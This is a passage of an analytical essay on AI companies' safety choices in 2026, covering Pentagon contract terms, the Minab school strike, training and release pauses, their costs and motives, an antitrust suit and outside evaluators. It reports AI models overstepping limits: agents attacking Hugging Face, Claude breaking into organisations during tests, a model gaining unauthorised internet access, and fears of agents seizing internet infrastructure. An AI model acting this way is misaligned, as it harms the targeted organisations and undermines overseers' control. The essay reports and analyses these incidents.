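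The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database. Maven had reduced the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Pentagon had also cut the teams that protect civilians, and that none of their members reviewed the site. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

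Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played in the strike. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" but said it had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. He also said policy had to stay in the hands of military decision makers. He had no access to records of how the military used Claude, so he was taking it on trust that the military respected Anthropic's rule.

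The ban on autonomous weapons would not have protected the school in Minab. It requires a human to approve a strike, and if the officials are right, the people involved relied on software to catch their mistakes. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, whose index gives Anthropic the highest overall grade, warns that very fast targeting could reduce human approval to a "rubber stamp". A requirement to confirm what each site is used for today would have been more relevant, but it would have involved Anthropic in the operational decisions that Amodei says belong to the military.

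### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's attack on Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also claims that the agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

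The contract nevertheless allows use for "all lawful purposes". It bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The policy it cites calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons.

The first version of the surveillance terms had a similar weakness. It prohibited "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, but critics told Fortune (2026) that existing powers allow some domestic surveillance and that the Pentagon could change its policies. OpenAI replies that the contract locks in the laws and policies in force when it was signed. On 2 March, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies, and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need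 a new agreement. TechRadar reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original wording had left legitimate questions unanswered.

The amendment covers the same purchased records that Amodei had warned about, so his refusal may have improved the terms OpenAI got. But the amendment still bans only intentional surveillance, and OpenAI has not published the whole contract. The Intercept (2026) writes that OpenAI's changing explanations raised more doubts about how far the company would go along with the government.

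OpenAI relies more on technical controls than on contract wording. Its models run only in the cloud, with filters that the company controls, and OpenAI staff with security clearance help oversee their use. OpenAI could therefore learn more about what the military does than Amodei knew about Minab. OpenAI also argues that a model in the cloud cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need a model on board. This argument is less convincing, because a model in the cloud could select a target and send it to a weapon over a data link.

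Google reached an agreement for classified work in April 2026. The Information reported that the agreement allows the models to be used for "any lawful government purpose" and includes wording that they should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires the company to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If the report is accurate, Google kept less control than OpenAI, which says it decides for itself which safeguards to run.

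Employees at both OpenAI and Google objected. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the Pentagon deal. Hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, but Google signed anyway. In 2018, staff protests had led Google to end its part in Maven and adopt a written ban. Employees may have less power now because Google has more to lose by staying out, or because a rival would take the work at once.

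### Who should set the limits

Many people who dislike autonomous weapons still think that elected governments should decide how to use them, since voters can remove a president but not Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. A commander also needs to know that a supplier will not withdraw a tool during an operation. Only a handful of companies make the best models, so the military cannot easily replace one that refuses. Amodei accepts much of this and says that military decisions belong to the government.

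This is a strong argument against companies judging individual operations, but a weaker one against limits agreed in advance. The Pentagon can reject such limits before it signs and buy from another company. Judge Lin's ruling protects the right of both customer and supplier to refuse the other's terms. Companies also know how often their models make mistakes, and they would be careless to sell one for a task it cannot do reliably.

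"Any lawful use" also gives voters less power than it appears to. Congress has not decided whether AI may analyse purchased data about millions of Americans, so the decision falls to the department that wants to do it. Outside scrutiny of that department is limited. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Hegseth's advisers told staff to withhold the Minab report until after the November elections. Amnesty International USA reports that a Senate committee had earlier voted to restrict Hegseth's travel money until he released it.

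Company rules are no more dependable, because executives can rewrite them when the market changes, as all four companies did in 2024 and 2025. The rules also vary between companies, so the Pentagon can choose the supplier with the loosest ones. A law passed by Congress would answer the democratic objection and bind the Pentagon whichever company it hired. Anthropic could then insist on the same limit without losing a contract over it.

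## The pauses and delays of 2026

A company that slows its own development, like one that turns down a military contract, risks a rival taking what it gives up. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted or postponed some of their work in 2026, often after their models had broken into other organisations' computers. These decisions come closest to showing what the two companies will give up for safety, though several lasted only weeks.

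### What the companies stopped

The August entries in the table and the terms of the September pause come from the companies' own announcements. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several of the incidents that led to them.

| Announced | What stopped | How long, or until when | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: general release of its Mythos model | February to June | Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for the public |
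| 18 August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release | Two weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August | The same attack |
| 31 August | Anthropic: outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Claude had broken into three organisations during tests |
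| By 25 September | OpenAI: training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | No end date; the restart depended on new safeguards | A model had gained internet access without permission |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date at the time | Its researchers had raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
| 30 November | Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Anthropic |
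| 30 November | Anthropic: general release of some advanced models | Until they meet its standards | Anthropic found their safeguards inadequate |

As described, OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes it as a delay in training the company's most powerful models. But OpenAI's wording referred to work "with tool-use (defined broadly)", meaning work in which a model can browse the web or run programs, so other training may have continued. OpenAI would also decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough to restart.

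Reports also differ on the scope of Anthropic's most recent hold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, the company postponed only some of these models and separately limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued.

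New products appeared soon after most of these announcements. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. A model that close to release had presumably finished most of its training, so the hold probably affected later models more. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very critical of Anthropic, points out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the same month it had planned to start training their successor.

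Those releases are compatible with the training delay because Anthropic postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Further training and testing follow, so a product usually reaches customers months after pretraining begins. A delay in November 2026 therefore affects what Anthropic can sell in 2027, not what it could have sold that autumn. The hold on finished models affects sales sooner.

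### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic planned to use the six weeks to make its models harder to steal and to improve alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime.

Anthropic had already started some of the security work. Mathur reports that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up highly restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. For alignment, it is improving its training tasks and data. Before adopting a major new training method, it now checks how the method affects safety and how easily people can still monitor the model.

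Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. In November it began moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. That is about 2% of its 5,300 employees, but almost as many as the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found there, a count Anthropic considers too low. Moving experienced people is a larger sacrifice than hiring 100 newcomers because it also slows the work they leave, though its value will depend on how long they stay in their new roles.

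Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may still use it for alignment, security and other safety work. The rule is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and to give researchers time to examine a model before it helps build the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring such a wait, initially of 60 to 90 days.

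Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days but waits before using it for research, and uses the previous model in the meantime. For waits of different lengths, the table shows how much less progress this invented company makes in those 120 days than it would with no wait.

| Wait | New model makes research 20% faster | New model makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2% less | 6% less |
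| 60 days | 8% less | 25% less |
| 90 days | 13% less | 38% less |

A longer wait slows a company most when each new model greatly speeds up research, which is when Amodei thinks a limit matters most. A 14-day wait slows a company only a little in either column, so the rule's main value is the time it allows for examination. Like a minimum share of compute for safety, the rule also gives a company a reason to relabel borderline projects.

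### Estimating the cost

Anthropic could still sell its existing models during the delay. It had $17 billion in revenue from July to September, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks, and most of that does not depend on the next model arriving on time. The delay costs it the extra revenue the next model would have brought in during the six weeks. That loss would be about $0.4 billion if the new model raised revenue by 5%, $1.6 billion at 20%, and $3.9 billion at 50%. These figures are based on July to September revenue, so the loss would be larger if sales had grown by the time the model was due.

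Idle chips could add to the cost of the delay. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost just under $10 billion from July to September, or about $4.6 billion every six weeks. If the postponed training would have used a quarter of that, and all those chips stood idle, Anthropic would waste about $1.2 billion. But it can use the chips for smaller experiments or to serve customers, so the true figure is probably much lower.

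On these assumptions, the delay costs between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars. That is a lot of money, but it is small compared with the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its share sale and the $131.8 billion it already had in cash and short-term investments.

The loss of time may matter more. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. Six weeks also covers more progress than it used to. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches reports the range as 1.3 to 3 times. At the earlier pace, six weeks of progress would have taken about 12 weeks, with a range of 8 to 18.

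Anthropic probably lost more by holding back Mythos for about four months, since the model was finished and ready to earn money. Amodei wrote in October that the company had likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. This is his own estimate, made while defending Anthropic's record. Despite the hold, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

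Outsiders cannot reliably estimate how much the lost lead was worth. Rivals do not disclose how advanced their unreleased models are, and the value of being first depends on how many customers would have switched and stayed. The cost of OpenAI's September pause is even harder to estimate, because the company did not say when the pause would end or how much work it stopped.

Anthropic's delay may also have been shorter than it appears. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day training begins. The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October provides some confirmation. In it, the company wrote that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to guard against theft. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

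### Fear of disaster, courts and regulators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because he thinks the danger has grown: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little about deception or loss of control from the models of that time. Current models, he argues, misbehave in ways worth studying.

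His argument calls for much more time than the six weeks Anthropic has given up. He writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He may see the delay as a first step, and he says a coordinated slowdown would let companies gain that time without losing ground to one another.

The November delay is some evidence that Amodei means what he says. OpenAI had to respond somehow to a public attack by its own agents, but Amodei says Anthropic faced neither an incident nor a credible concern about one. However, protecting a model from thieves is also good business, because Anthropic would bear a large share of the loss if someone copied a product that was so expensive to build. A company that cared only about profit would pay for much of that protection, although it might not stop training to do so. The time spent on alignment is better evidence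 of concern for other people.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, since businesses will not want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. Shelving it may therefore have served both profit and safety.

Fear of courts and regulators is a plausible cause of all these decisions, and the pressure grew during the autumn. On 12 November four nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or releasing new models until safety measures catch up. HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, a machine-assisted summary of other reports, adds that Democrats who want to regulate AI had just won control of Congress. A company under this pressure would like to show a judge or a new committee chair that it can restrain itself.

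But neither the lawsuit nor the election can explain why Anthropic chose to delay, because the prospectus had disclosed the decision on 26 October, before either happened. They may have influenced how prominently Amodei announced the delay a month later. Earlier pressures, such as the Federal Trade Commission's investigation, could have played a part in the decision.

Amodei's position on liability also counts slightly against this explanation. In passages quoted in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes weakening existing liability and says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company mainly afraid of the courts would probably ask for that protection.

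### Pressure from staff

The clearest sign of staff influence is OpenAI's decision to stop the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Their warnings reached people who could act on them, but this does not prove that the researchers could have forced the decision, since executives may have agreed with them. Days later, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over confidential material.

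In July, senior employees at several companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI research. Researcher Jacob Coxon then publicly resigned from Anthropic shortly before Amodei's September essay. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks Coxon helped bring worries about safety to a much wider public.

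Amodei (2026) believes that recruits can influence a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. Zvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much it matters in hiring.

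Employees also have reasons to resist delays. Many hold shares worth millions of dollars, and those who build new models may not want to wait. Some staff wanted caution, but the evidence does not show how many.

### The share sale and smaller rivals

Some people read Amodei's September essay as an advertisement for Anthropic's coming share sale. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the company had by then confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Warnings about a technology's power can make it sound valuable, and a reputation for care may reassure investors who worry about scandals.

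Tech Trenches makes the broader charge that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to product launches and financial events, though it admits it cannot prove that anyone timed them. The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any date would have looked suspicious. Anthropic released models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. Of the 80 days from the first essay to the second, all but five fell within two weeks of one of those events.

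The announcement of the delay came 11 days after the share sale, so it could not have raised the price Anthropic received. Before the sale, the prospectus listed the delay as a risk rather than a selling point, and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the rise is poor evidence that caution is profitable or that investors expect the delay to cost nothing. Investors had been able to read about the delay for more than a month. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was also adding the company to its global indexes at the end of that day's trading, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy shares.

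A unilateral delay gives every other company six weeks to catch up, so it doesn't fit another suspicion, that the leading companies want to hold smaller ones back. Amodei's proposed law fits that suspicion better. It would require risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies and a waiting period, which a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford more easily than a new competitor can. The law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small firms, though it would still cover a firm trying to reach the frontier.

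Anthropic has also asked for less in private than Amodei does in public. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill the company circulated in Congress in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, though Anthropic later said it would change that provision. In his essay, Amodei supports stronger powers and would let states go further in most areas. He may have changed his mind in the intervening weeks, or the draft may show what Anthropic thought Congress would accept. Either way, the bill Anthropic eventually supports will be better evidence of what it wants than the essay.

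### Slowing down together

A company loses much less by slowing down if its rivals do the same. Amodei proposed in September that they should, in three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

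Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India observes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

OpenAI's quick promise is the best evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice pushes others to copy it. But a company sacrifices much less by letting evaluators in than by giving up a lead. The day Anthropic announced its training delay, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but specified no number, timetable or enforcement body.

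Governments were less welcoming. President Trump dismissed the idea that AI might take over the world as "a HOAX", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chinese state media saw an American attempt to hold China back. Amodei had given them some grounds for that view, since he wants to keep export controls on China while asking for its cooperation.

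Antitrust law is another obstacle to an agreement to slow down, though it generally lets a company do so alone. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company behind Grok. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to slow development, which would reduce the value of a subscription. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

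The subscribers rely mainly on the company heads' 12 September replies to Amodei's essay, and trace the coordination back to the July statement by senior staff. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

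The plaintiffs' case depends on whether the replies amounted to an agreement or were just similar opinions. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin the work. He may have meant steps each company could take alone, which the plaintiffs accept, but they could try to present his words as agreeing to Amodei's proposal.

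The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and take its dispute to private arbitration, and the subscribers opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge had refused the separation by 16 November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

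The subscribers accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of agreeing to slow down, while the nonprofits accuse them of developing AI too fast. A company can reduce both risks by slowing down alone, but it then falls behind its rivals. This may be one reason Amodei calls Anthropic's November measures voluntary and unilateral. A law requiring every company to wait would remove the need for a private agreement.

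### Evaluators inside the companies

Even a lawful agreement would need a way to check that each company was keeping it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are more willing to stop when they can see their rivals stop. Amodei assigns the checking to outside evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks.

The first independent evaluators have started work at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

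The access has three levels, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is the only organisation at the highest level. Groups at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

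METR can publish its findings without permission, but Anthropic can remove details in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and parts of a model's design. METR may explain in general terms what Anthropic removed and whether it agrees. These terms are stricter on Anthropic than those for METR's November assessment of the company's research. METR writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment. METR began it in August, two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, which may explain the difference. METR's next report should show whether the stricter terms make more of the evidence public.

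Zvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full access it promised, because companies that give outsiders access still want to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI's arrangements are also less clear than Anthropic's. OpenAI promised access in September and was still completing contracts with outside assessors in October.

Evaluators could also make a delay easier to believe. METR's staff could look at Anthropic's training schedule and confirm when pretraining starts, or check which projects used a new model during its first 14 days. An evaluator with access to several companies could tell each of them that the others had kept a promised delay, without revealing any company's research. But Tech Trenches notes that Amodei has not said anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of them.
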